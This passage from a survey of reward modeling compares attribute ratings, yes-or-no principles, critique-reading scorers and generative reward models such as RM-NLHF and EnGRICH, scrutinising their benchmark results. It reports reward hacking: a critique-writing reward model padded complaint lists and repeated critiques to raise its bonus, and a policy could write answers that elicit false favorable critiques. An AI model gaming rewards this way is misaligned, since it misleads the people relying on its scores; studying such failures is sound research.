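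Correctness accounts for almost all of that figure, so the figure supports the choice of attributes less than it seems to. Correctness alone explains 72.7 percent of the variation in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, 0.8525), and the other three attributes together add only about 0.3 percentage points. The remaining 27 percent could come from qualities that nobody rated, from attributes that combine in ways a weighted sum cannot capture, or from inconsistent ratings.

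Annotators were also no more consistent in rating the narrower attributes than in rating helpfulness. In *HelpSteer2*, agreement after quality checks, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for coherence and complexity. The last three scores may be lower partly because the project removed answers whose helpfulness ratings differed widely, but did no similar check on the other attributes. However, verbosity, coherence and complexity also had the lowest agreement in the first ratings collected. Nearly all the answers were coherent, which left few real differences in coherence for annotators to agree on.

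*HelpSteer2* argues that attribute ratings make reward models more accurate because they contain more information than a comparison. For example, a model that predicts verbosity separately should be less likely to mistake length for quality. The paper's main evidence is that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 73.9 percent when trained on an older set of pairwise preferences.

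The format cannot explain most of this gap, because in the same results the Llama model scored only 66.1 when trained on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five ratings. HelpSteer2 used stronger models to write the answers, more varied prompts, and at least three annotators per answer instead of one. Any of these differences may matter more than whether people rate attributes or compare answers.

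### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) controlled for the choice of prompts and answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting ratings and preferences on the same answers. Annotators rated both answers to a HelpSteer2 prompt on the five attributes, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different parts of this feedback.

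| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five attribute ratings | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0% |
| Preferences, without their strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. With this weighting, reward models trained on preferences were about as accurate as those trained on ratings. Adding the other four attributes to helpfulness did not improve accuracy and may have lowered it slightly, though differences of less than a point could be noise.

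The best result in the table came from combining two kinds of overall judgment, helpfulness ratings and comparisons between answers. Comparisons capture some preferences that a five-point rating is too coarse to show. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

This is the closest thing to a fair test of attribute ratings for text, and they showed no advantage in accuracy. But RewardBench may have been too easy to show much of one. After further adjustment, the researchers' best model reached 94.1 percent, the highest RewardBench score at the start of October 2024. RewardBench 2, published in 2025, is much harder. Attribute ratings are also still useful for other purposes, such as selecting training answers that score at least 3 for correctness. A Bradley–Terry model can't be used this way because its scores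 are only relative.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed attribute weights are a questionable choice for a general chatbot, because safety matters far more when someone asks about explosives than when someone asks for help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the prompt.

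The model builds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that had already been trained on preferences and was kept frozen. A linear layer, fitted to ratings from eight datasets, predicts scores for 19 attributes. A small gating network reads the frozen model's representation of the prompt and assigns each attribute a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The gating network learned to set these weights from ten datasets of pairwise preferences, using the Bradley–Terry loss, so nobody had to set them by hand.

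Most of the attributes correlated with verbosity, so any positive combination would have favored long answers. Wang and colleagues corrected each attribute score by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

corrected score = attribute score − λ × verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each attribute so that its corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correction holds on average over that dataset, so length could still raise the score on some kinds of prompt.

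ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the preference-trained model it was built on. It was more accurate than that model on difficult chat questions (76.8 percent versus 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 versus 86.4), but less accurate on ordinary chat (96.9 versus 99.4).

These gains may not come from the attributes. ArmoRM was also trained on several hundred thousand other ratings and preference pairs, many labeled by GPT-4. About 80,000 of the pairs came from a project on checking mathematical solutions, and those alone could have improved reasoning. Wang and colleagues did not train an ordinary reward model on the same data for comparison.

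The tests also lack a control in which a gating network combines 19 unlabeled directions learned from the same preferences. The attribute scores are linear functions of the frozen model's internal representation, and the gating weights are fixed for any one prompt, so the final reward is also a linear function of that representation, as in an ordinary reward model. The only difference is that its coefficients change with the prompt, which would also be true of the control. If the control did equally well, the names and ratings of the attributes would make the model easier to interpret but no more accurate.

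### Turning comments into yes-or-no principles

A fixed list of attributes will omit some qualities that matter for particular answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, instead extracted the attributes from what people had written. The name stands for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback. They started with HelpSteer3's written comments on pairs of answers to 40,821 prompts and converted them as follows:

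1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, read each comment and listed the principles it applied, such as "accuracy of information". For each principle, the model had to cite the relevant words and say whether the answer satisfied it: yes, no or partially.
2. A text-matching program rejected principles whose cited words did not appear, at least approximately, in the comment. This removed 2.2 percent.
3. The researchers removed "helpfulness", because it describes overall quality, and every principle marked "partially", which was 13.8 percent of them.
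4. They kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had mentioned a similar one for the same answer, according to a model that measures similarity of meaning.

From the critique of Answer A about the Moon, the first step might extract "accuracy: no" and "clarity: yes". The accuracy label would be kept only if the other annotators had also commented on accuracy. This last filter was by far the strictest, cutting 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. It protects against one person's odd opinions, but it probably also discards many valid complaints, because annotators often overlook faults they would mark on another day. In a check of 126 extracted principles, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extraction 88.9 percent of the time.

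Wang and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to output "yes" or "no" depending on whether an answer satisfies a given principle. The reward is log P(yes) − log P(no), so a 90 percent probability of "yes" gives a reward of about 2.2. The model has no rule for combining principles. Users choose one principle for each type of prompt, which amounts to giving that principle all the weight.

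The comparison model learned from ordinary preferences between the same answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test whether a reward model identifies the correct or otherwise appropriate answer. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted.

| Training and testing | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preferences | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
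| One yes-or-no question about helpfulness | 79.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Many principles, tested only on accuracy | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| Many principles, tested on one chosen for each category | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

The improvement on hard pairs is the most convincing result. It persists when the model judges every answer by accuracy alone, so it does not depend on choosing the right principle for each category. About half of it appears with a single yes-or-no question about helpfulness, without separate attributes. Sun likewise found that reward models trained to classify answers as good or bad generally beat Bradley–Terry models on two datasets, including HelpSteer. Training on many principles accounts for the rest of the improvement. The model did slightly worse on easy pairs, however, scoring 85.5 compared with 89.2 for the preference-trained model.

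The overall scores are less convincing because the choice of principle gave the model information that its competitor lacked. For RM-Bench's safety questions, the researchers asked about "safety compliance" when the right response was a refusal and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it was to help, so the principle indicated which kind of answer to favor. With accuracy as the only principle, the model's safety score fell from 96.9 to 92.2, close to the preference-trained model's 91.4. The same change removed 5.4 points of its 7.4-point lead on JudgeBench. The original principle for JudgeBench's reasoning problems was "ethical compliance", which is not what those problems test.

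The advantage also depended on model size. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the principle-based version scored only 1.1 points higher than the preference-trained one on each benchmark.

Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to test whether a reward model can follow a principle. It contains 487 pairs in which all three annotators agreed that one answer satisfies a principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other does not. The principle-based model was right 91.6 percent of the time, and the preference-trained model, which was not told the principle, was right 89.5 percent of the time, a difference of about ten pairs. The benchmark is a weak test of following instructions because the answer that fails on the principle is probably also worse overall in most of these pairs. Pairs in which the answer that satisfies the principle is worse in other respects would test this better.

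A second version of the principle-based model, built on Qwen3-32B, writes out its reasoning before it answers yes or no. It scored 86.2 on RM-Bench and 81.4 on JudgeBench, but only 83.8 on PrincipleBench, below every reward model in the study that scores answers without reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness and too little to qualities such as clarity. The JudgeBench score was the highest on the public leaderboard on September 24, 2025, but that ranking is now more than a year old and is weak evidence of which reward model is best today.

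The researchers also trained a policy with this version. On Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts on which a language model judges the answers, the policy's score rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the preference-based reward model. Only one of the two reward models reasoned before scoring, so the difference may be due to the reasoning as much as to the principles.

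### Keeping the direct score

A missing attribute is a risk when the final reward depends only on the attributes. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) avoids this by keeping an ordinary preference-trained reward model and adding four features to it: the answer's length, whether it refuses the request, its toxicity, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. The reward is the sum of a score from the text, a weighted score from the features, and a term for how the text and the features interact.

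Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models on Anthropic's dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Given only the text, every model had a ROC-AUC below 0.74. Adding features that programs calculated from the prompts and answers improved all ten models, and the best reached 0.84. Because these features came from the same text and required no further human labels, the improvement suggests that the text-only models had not used some of the information already available to them.

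However, some of these features may be easy to exploit in training, since a policy can make its answers longer or repeat words from the prompt.

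## Accuracy tests of reward models that write or learn from critiques

A critique can point out a fault that a reward model would otherwise miss, such as the false sentence in Answer A about the Moon. Some researchers give a scoring model a critique that another model wrote, while others train generative reward models, which write their own critiques. In both cases, people usually supply only the overall preference. More recent work also trains the critiques directly, by rewarding a generative reward model for giving the same reasons as human annotators.

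### Scoring models that read a critique

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, started with about 5,000 human preference pairs. They had a language model critique each answer separately on qualities such as truthfulness and instruction following. They then appended each critique to its answer and trained an ordinary reward model on the combined text. The same language model also critiqued the test answers.

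The experiments used six critics and three starting models for the scorer. Two of the starting models were base checkpoints, trained only to predict text. The third, Command R, was a chat model that had already had some preference training. The table gives the mean score across the four RewardBench categories for four of the critics.

| Critiques written by | Llama 2 7B, base | Command 35B, base | Command R 35B |
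|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy by 8 and 11 points for the base checkpoints but by only 1 point for Command R, and every other critic lowered Command R's accuracy. Even with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, the 35B base checkpoint remained less accurate than Command R without critiques. So critiques partly made up for training that the scorer lacked.

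The absolute accuracies should be read with caution. On ordinary chat questions, the Llama scorer was right only 20 percent of the time without critiques and 25 percent with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. Both figures are far below chance, so the scorer has learned something systematic that is wrong on this test. Ye and colleagues also estimate that one good critique is as useful as about 40 ordinary preference pairs, though their results for Command R suggest that this ratio depends heavily on the starting model.

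### Content or extra computation

A scorer that reads a critique processes more text before it gives a score, and this extra computation might help even if the critique contained nothing useful. The results for the base checkpoints count against this explanation. Every critic received the same instructions and gave the scorer extra text to read, but the 35B checkpoint gained 1 point from the weakest critic and 11 from the strongest.

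The Command R results also suggest that processing more text does not by itself improve accuracy. When Command R scored answers using its own critiques, it had more text to process but no outside knowledge, and its accuracy fell by almost 4 points. This does not rule out a benefit from the extra computation, because 5,000 examples may have been too few for a finished chat model to adapt to the new format.

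It is less clear which part of the content helped. GPT-4 Turbo was a much stronger model than any of the scorers, and its critiques probably revealed its overall rating of each answer. A scorer could infer that rating from the tone and ignore the reasons. Giving the scorer only the rating, without the explanation, could separate the two effects. Ye and colleagues gave another model, Command R+, its own critiques when it judged answers directly, and its mean accuracy rose from 39 to 51 percent. Both figures are near or below chance, so they don't settle much.

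### Models that write their own critique

A generative reward model needs no separate critic. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), the model's output can end in a score for one answer, such as 3 out of 5, or in a choice between two answers. The survey's examples include DeepSeek-GRM, a general-purpose model that also writes the principles it scores by. In RLBFF, by contrast, the user had to choose a principle for each type of prompt.

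Developers commonly use one of two methods to train a reward model to write critiques without human examples. They can have the model write several critiques with scores, then train it to imitate those whose scores agree with the human preference. Or they can use reinforcement learning to reward the model whenever its final choice matches that preference. Both methods use the preference label to determine which critiques the model learns from, without checking the reasoning in them.

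*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several public reward models on seven sets of human or verified preferences. This Alibaba team is not the NVIDIA team that collected the HelpSteer data. RM-R1 and RRM are generative models trained by reinforcement learning on whether their choices were right or wrong. Both started from reasoning models that DeepSeek released, so the table shows how much the training added.

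| Model | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reasoning model, untrained as a judge | 52.1 | 66.7 | – |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 | – |
| RRM | 58.9 | 70.1 | – |
| Best model that scores without a critique | 68.7 | – | 71.8 |

At the smaller size, the generative models were about 10 points worse than the best scoring model, although they used far more computation per answer. Writing a critique therefore does not guarantee accuracy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of writing critiques, because the models were trained on different data and the scoring model started from Llama 3.1, not Qwen.

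Wang and colleagues conclude that generative reward models benefit more from size than scoring models do, but the underlying reasoning model explains the gains in this table. The untrained judge improved by almost 15 points between 7 and 32 billion parameters, more than RM-R1 or RRM did. Reward training added 5 to 7 points at the smaller size and only 3 to 4 at the larger. None of these comparisons includes a version of RM-R1 or RRM trained on the same data to give its choice immediately, so they cannot isolate what writing the critique contributes.

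### Right choices for wrong reasons

Rewarding only the final choice also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right choice by luck, a weakness that Wang and colleagues set out to measure. A model that reasons badly will rarely reach the right number in a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, but it will choose correctly between two answers half the time. Developers of mathematical models often discard multiple-choice and true-or-false questions for this reason, but a pairwise comparison always has two possible outcomes.

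Suppose a generative reward model writes sound critiques for half of all pairs and always chooses correctly when it does. For the other half it writes an unsound critique and in effect tosses a coin. It will be right on 50 percent of the pairs for good reasons and on another 25 percent by luck, so its accuracy will be 75 percent, and a third of its right choices will rest on unsound critiques. More generally, if a share s of the critiques is sound,

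accuracy = (1 + s) / 2

share of right choices with unsound critiques = (1 − s) / (1 + s)

Wang and colleagues compared each model's critique with the human one on the validation pairs of HelpSteer3 and counted how often a right choice came with a critique that did not match. This was extremely rare for mathematical problems. The last column of the table combines their two measurements on the assumption that wrong choices always come with unsound critiques, which was almost true in their data.

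| Model | Accuracy | Right choices with unsound critiques | Accuracy when the critique is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 58% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 44.2% | 45% |

By this calculation, the models' choices were about as accurate as chance when their critiques did not match, which fits the explanation that they were guessing.

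However, the measure probably exaggerates the problem. It counts a critique as unsound if it gives a valid reason that the annotators did not mention, and the translation studies found that people overlook many faults they would mark on another day. The assumption about wrong choices is also partly built into the measure, because a critique matches only if it makes the same point about the same answer, and a critique that favors the wrong answer will seldom do that. So the shares are evidence that models and annotators give different reasons, but weaker evidence that the models' reasons are bad.

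### A reward for the reasons

Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, pays a bonus when the generative reward model chooses correctly and its reasons match the human ones. The reward for one judgment is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the choice is wrong,
- 1 + λ · m if the choice is right, where m is 1 for a matching critique and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model judges the same pair several times, and training reinforces judgments whose reward is above the group's average and discourages those below it. In a group of eight judgments with the same proportions as the earlier example, four are right with sound critiques, two are right by luck, and two are wrong. If the reward depends only on the choice, the average is 0.75, and training reinforces the lucky critiques as strongly as the sound ones.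 With λ = 0.5, the rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0 respectively and the average is 1, so the lucky critiques get no reinforcement.

The bonus also helps on easy pairs. If all eight choices are right, a reward for the choice alone is the same for every judgment, so the model learns nothing from it. With the bonus, training still favors the sound critiques over the others.

A wrong choice never earns a bonus. Without this rule, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was about half a point lower, and its critiques stopped improving or got worse late in training.

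### How a language model compares two critiques

A language model, GPT-5 mini in the training runs, decides whether two critiques match. It lists the key arguments in each, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own, and counts how many they share. Precision is the share of the model's arguments that also appear in the human critique, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the model found. The two combine into an F1 score:

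F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The critique earns the bonus if its F1 exceeds 0.5. Suppose the human critique of the two Moon answers rests on one fatal error, the two-week cycle. A model that finds this error and gives one other key argument has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so it gets the bonus. If it gives two other key arguments, its precision falls to 1/3 and its F1 to exactly 0.5, so it gets no bonus, even if both of those arguments are true.

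Wang and colleagues validated this measure on only 49 examples, in which they had judged the correctness of the model's critique themselves. With GPT-5 mini, the measure agreed with their judgments on 42 examples, or 86 percent, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 93 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used to measure the shares of unsound critiques, it agreed on 45.

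The task may also have been easier than these figures suggest. When GPT-4o mini judged whether each critique was correct without seeing the human one, it agreed with the researchers on only 13 of the 49. Most likely, it approved nearly every critique and most of them were bad. If so, rejecting every critique would have been right about 36 times, not far below GPT-5 mini's 42.

Still, comparing critiques with a human-written one worked much better than having a model judge them directly. GPT-5 mini agreed with the researchers on only 24 examples when it was used this way. The human critique supplied information for judging the critiques that the model did not have or did not use.

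The measure could also be gamed. Wang and colleagues at first rewarded recall alone, and the reward model learned to produce very long lists of complaints. The training reward rose while accuracy on the benchmarks fell. If the human critique makes two points, a list of twenty that includes both has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.1 and its F1 only 0.18.

The problem continued with F1. Late in longer training runs, the model began to repeat the same critique over and over, which raised the bonus while its choices got worse. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first and score repetitive critiques zero. A reward model trained by reinforcement learning is itself a policy, so it can hack the reward for its critiques just as a chat model can hack the reward for its answers.

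### Extending human critiques to other data

Few preference datasets contain human critiques. Of the 164,062 pairs in RM-NLHF's training set, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 included them. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained an auxiliary model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the generated critique. MetaRM learns from the HelpSteer3 pairs, where comparing the generated critique with a human one gives the correct reward, and then supplies the bonus for the other pairs. The reward for a right choice is MetaRM's prediction or 1, whichever is higher, so a prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3 and a prediction below 1 gives a reward of 1.

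MetaRM's predictions become less accurate as the reward model's critiques change, so the researchers updated MetaRM at every training step. In a smaller experiment, they used human critiques for half of HelpSteer3 and treated the other half as having none. Giving the bonus only on the first half worked worse than giving no bonus. They attribute this to inconsistent rewards, since judgments of the same quality received a higher reward on some pairs than on others. Using a regularly updated MetaRM for the second half gave results about as good as using human critiques for all of the data.

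MetaRM was less reliable on its own. When it supplied the entire reward for the second half, without a check on the final choice, average accuracy rose slightly for a Qwen model but fell 2 points for a Llama model. The Llama model's RewardBench 2 score dropped from 52 to 36.

It is less certain that critiques from HelpSteer3 suit other kinds of data. Adapting MetaRM to the other datasets barely changed its average, which was 63.3 with adaptation and 63.4 without. Wang and colleagues argue from this that the critiques do suit other data, but the only labels available for the adaptation marked choices as right or wrong. They acknowledge that the critiques may not carry over to groups of people with different regional or cultural preferences.

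### What the critique reward added

The fairest test of RM-NLHF is a comparison with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same 164,062 pairs with the same settings but without the bonus.

| Benchmark | Reward for the choice only | With the critique bonus |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 71.3 | 73.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 54.4 | 57.6 |
| SCAN-HPD | 67.1 | 68.2 |
| HREF | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| LitBench | 65.4 | 65.8 |
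| WQ-Arena | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| WPB | 53.3 | 55.2 |
| Average | 61.6 | 63.4 |

The bonus raised scores on every benchmark, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Wang and colleagues report an overall score of 64.8 with the bonus, which would be an average gain of 3.2 points. However, the model's seven scores average 63.4, so the gain is 1.9. The gains on two of the three writing benchmarks, LitBench and WQ-Arena, were among the smallest, which is disappointing for a method meant for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

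The model also beat RRM, the better of the two public models built on the same base, by 4.5 points. Training without the bonus produced more than half of that lead, so that part came from the data or other details of training. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0, compared with 70.4 for RM-R1. Wang and colleagues did not train a model of that size without the bonus, so how much the critiques help it is unknown.

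### EnGRICH: a checklist from human critiques

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, object that RM-NLHF reduces a detailed human critique to a single number. They instead used a large model, Qwen3.7-Max, to convert human critiques into lists of key points, then trained a smaller model on these lists to write one to five key points for any pair of answers. A second small model, the verifier, checks the generative reward model's critique against each key point and labels the point as matched, missing, or incorrect (contradicted by the critique). Neither small model is needed after the reward model is trained.

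If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With two matches, one omission and one contradiction, q is 4/7, or 0.57. If the contradiction were an omission, q would be 0.67, so a false claim lowers q more than an omission does. A correct choice receives a reward of 1 + 0.5q. The reward therefore rises gradually with the quality of the critique, whereas RM-NLHF gives either the full bonus or none.

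The checklist also helps with hard pairs. When all eight judgments of a pair are wrong, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. The reward model then gets back one of its failed critiques, along with the checklist and the verifier's labels but not the right choice, and judges the pair again. If it now chooses correctly, the new judgment replaces the failed one in the group.

The checklist writer also continues to train. On pairs with human critiques, it is trained to rank the reward model's critiques as the human-derived checklist would. On other pairs, it is trained only to rank critiques that led to correct choices above those that led to wrong ones.

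The formula counts only what a critique does with the listed points, so extra claims don't lower the score, even if they are false. This looks risky given the RM-NLHF results, because, as with recall, a model could raise its score by listing every complaint it can think of. Li and colleagues found that their model's critiques were about as long as those of the other methods, so it had not learned to do this in a single pass through the data. A longer training run would be a better test.

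The comparison used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques from HelpSteer3. Nearly half of these 12,000 involved general requests, and the rest involved code, science or languages other than English. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks, six of which also appear in the RM-NLHF results.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitation of human critiques and choices | 61.4 | 65.2 |
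| Reward for the choice only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH gained about 3 points over a reward for the choice alone. RM-NLHF gained 0.3 points with one base model and lost 0.2 with the other, so Li and colleagues did not reproduce the benefit that its developers reported. Their test was not an exact replication, because they used a third as many human critiques, other base models and a shorter run. They also had more reason to tune their own method, EnGRICH, than a competitor's. Nobody had yet tested EnGRICH independently in this way, and its lead could shrink as well. UniRRM, a public model with 14 billion parameters, was more accurate than EnGRICH in their tests, with an average of 71.2.

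Li and colleagues report that accuracy and critique quality both rose as they increased the number of human critiques from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, with the preference labels unchanged. This supports the idea that a small number of critiques can help a lot. But the critiques reached the checklist writer through Qwen3.7-Max, and with zero critiques the helper models also received no training examples from Qwen3.7-Max. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge. Having Qwen3.7-Max write the checklists without seeing any human critiques would show how much the human critiques contributed. Wang and colleagues suggest that human critiques may be unnecessary.

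### Whether better critiques lead to better choices

The table shows results from EnGRICH's experiments with parts of the method removed. "Unsound" is the share of correct choices whose critiques did not match the human ones, and accuracy is the average over the seven benchmarks.

| Version | Gemma: unsound | Gemma: accuracy | Qwen: unsound | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 17.1 | 70.3 | 28.1 | 69.2 |
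| No second attempts on hard pairs | 19.9 | 69.3 | 30.5 | 68.3 |
| Checklists used only where human critiques exist | 22.1 | 67.4 | 32.7 | 67.2 |
| Checklist writer stops learning early | 23.0 | 66.7 | 33.9 | 66.2 |
| No reward for critiques | 25.8 | 68.2 | 34.2 | 66.9 |

The complete method produced the best critiques and the most accurate choices with both base models, and rewarding critiques raised accuracy by a little over 2 points. But when the checklist writer stopped learning early, the critiques were sounder than with no critique reward, while the choices were less accurate. With Gemma, the choices were even less accurate than after training on choices alone. Evidently, a reward for critiques can improve the critiques but make the choices less accurate if the checklists do not suit the data.

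A model can also learn to write critiques by imitation without becoming a better judge. The Qwen model trained to reproduce human critiques and choices became less accurate than it was before training, and it lost 6 points on RewardBench 2.

EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the model trained on choices alone, so extra computation from writing more text cannot explain its advantage. However, training may have improved the model's choices and critiques together without making the choices depend on the critiques. Neither team reports testing this by replacing a critique with a false one just before the model chooses and seeing whether the choice changes.

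RM-NLHF's critiques were more useful for revising answers than those from the model trained on choices alone. Wang and colleagues had both models critique the same answers, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise the answers using only what each critique asked for. With RM-NLHF's critiques, the revised programs passed 87 percent of the tasks in HumanEval+, a programming test, compared with 82 percent with the other model's. On mathematics problems, the scores were 68.4 and 67.0. The words "incorrect" and "unusable" also became more frequent in the critiques, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less frequent. A later section covers policies that learn directly from such critiques.

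### From reward model to policy

In ordinary training with a reward model, the policy receives only the score, not the critique, so a better critique helps only if it improves the score. An undemanding test is to have the reward model pick the best of several answers. Wang and colleagues did this on the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval+.

| Answers to choose from | Reward model trained on choices only | RM-NLHF |
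|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| 8 | 75.0 | 86.0 |

With more answers to choose from, the model trained on choices alone picked slightly worse programs, while RM-NLHF picked much better ones. The critique reward made far more difference on code than one would expect from the 1.9-point gain in accuracy. This pattern did not appear on mathematics problems or the general prompts of Arena Hard v2, where both reward models improved the results and RM-NLHF's advantage with eight answers was less than 2 points.

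Both teams also trained policies for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 prompts. Their reward models choose between two answers, so they ranked the policy's answers to each prompt in a knockout tournament, eliminating answers after two losses, and based each answer's reward on its final rank. In Wang and colleagues' test, language-model judges preferred the RM-NLHF policy in 52 percent of comparisons and the policy trained with the choice-only reward model in 39 percent. The margin ranged from 5 to 23 points depending on the judge. The RM-NLHF policy wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers does not explain its lead.

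Li and colleagues tested policies on instruction-following, general answers and creative writing. Across the three tests, the RM-NLHF policy scored between 0.1 points lower and 0.6 points higher than the choice-only policy, while the EnGRICH policy scored 2 to 3 points higher than the choice-only policy on each. The EnGRICH policy followed instructions on 87.1 percent of prompts, compared with 84.8 percent for the untrained policy. Every other reward model made instruction-following slightly worse.

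Neither team trained a policy with an ordinary scoring model for comparison. The experiments therefore test whether a generative reward model should learn from human critiques, but not whether a policy benefits from a reward model that writes critiques. Neither team had people judge the final answers.

A run of 100 steps is also too short to show how well such a reward works when a policy is optimized against it for longer. Liang, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning* that generative reward models risk over-optimization because nobody can guarantee that their written reasoning is correct. A policy might learn to write answers that prompt a favorable but false critique, for example by stating that it has checked every fact. RM-NLHF's reward model started repeating itself only late in training, after a period in which the rising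 reward had looked like progress.

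## Training experiments with written corrections and comments

Researchers have also used comments and corrections to train the policy more directly, by turning them into answers to imitate, scores for individual words, or rewards for the passages they mention. These methods usually improved the policy. But language models wrote the comments and corrections in most of the experiments, and few of the comparisons with ordinary preferences were on equal terms.

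### A better answer to imitate

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call their method imitation learning from language feedback, or ILF. It has four steps:

1. The policy answers a prompt, and a person comments on the answer.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several revised answers, called refinements.
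3. A language model picks the refinement that best follows the comment.
4. Fine-tuning makes the policy more likely to give that refinement in response to the prompt alone.

Developers can then collect comments on the new policy's answers and repeat the process, although the main experiment used a single round.

Suppose someone comments that Answer A gives the length of half the Moon's cycle as the length of the whole cycle. One refinement might correct the figure, another might delete the sentence, and a third might change something else because the comment was misread. The policy trains only on the refinement picked in step 3, not on the comment or the original answer, so no single training example shows which words changed or why.

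Scheurer and colleagues chose among refinements by asking the language model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the new text incorporates the feedback. They scored each refinement as P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), averaged over five wordings of the question.

"Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale" tests Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, one worker chose the better of two summaries, commented on the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. A language model then revised the third summary using the comment. Policies fine-tuned on these revisions did as well as or better than policies fine-tuned on the workers' ideal summaries at every dataset size tested.

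Combining comments with comparisons gave the best results, better than either kind of feedback alone. The fine-tuned policy wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on comparisons picked one. Human evaluators preferred the chosen summary to a human-written one about 50.8 percent of the time.

The experiment is a poor test of written comments against preference comparisons because the two systems started from different models. The preference-only system chose among 64 summaries from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, while the system trained with comments started from the original GPT-3.

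An earlier version of the work, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), reported roughly human-level summaries after only 100 comments. The later study used a stronger human baseline, the workers' summaries. Evaluators preferred these 72 percent of the time to the Reddit summaries used as the earlier baseline. The researchers wrote the earlier comments themselves, and they describe the later ones, which came from many annotators, as much more diverse.

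The amount of data may matter too. CH-Wang and colleagues' policy gained nothing from imitating rewrites alone, but they had only 277 of them.

### Whether the refining model follows the comment

ILF fails if the refining model misinterprets the comment. Scheurer and colleagues tested models' ability to follow comments by asking them to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence that contained up to ten. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 percent of the time. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.2 percent of the time, and the smaller ones less than 2 percent. The instruction-tuned model that later wrote the refinements scored 35.8 percent.

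Language models have improved greatly since then, so the figures are out of date. But comments on real answers are harder to follow than a list of words to delete. If the model misinterprets a comment, it writes a bad answer, which the policy then learns to imitate unless the selection step rejects it.

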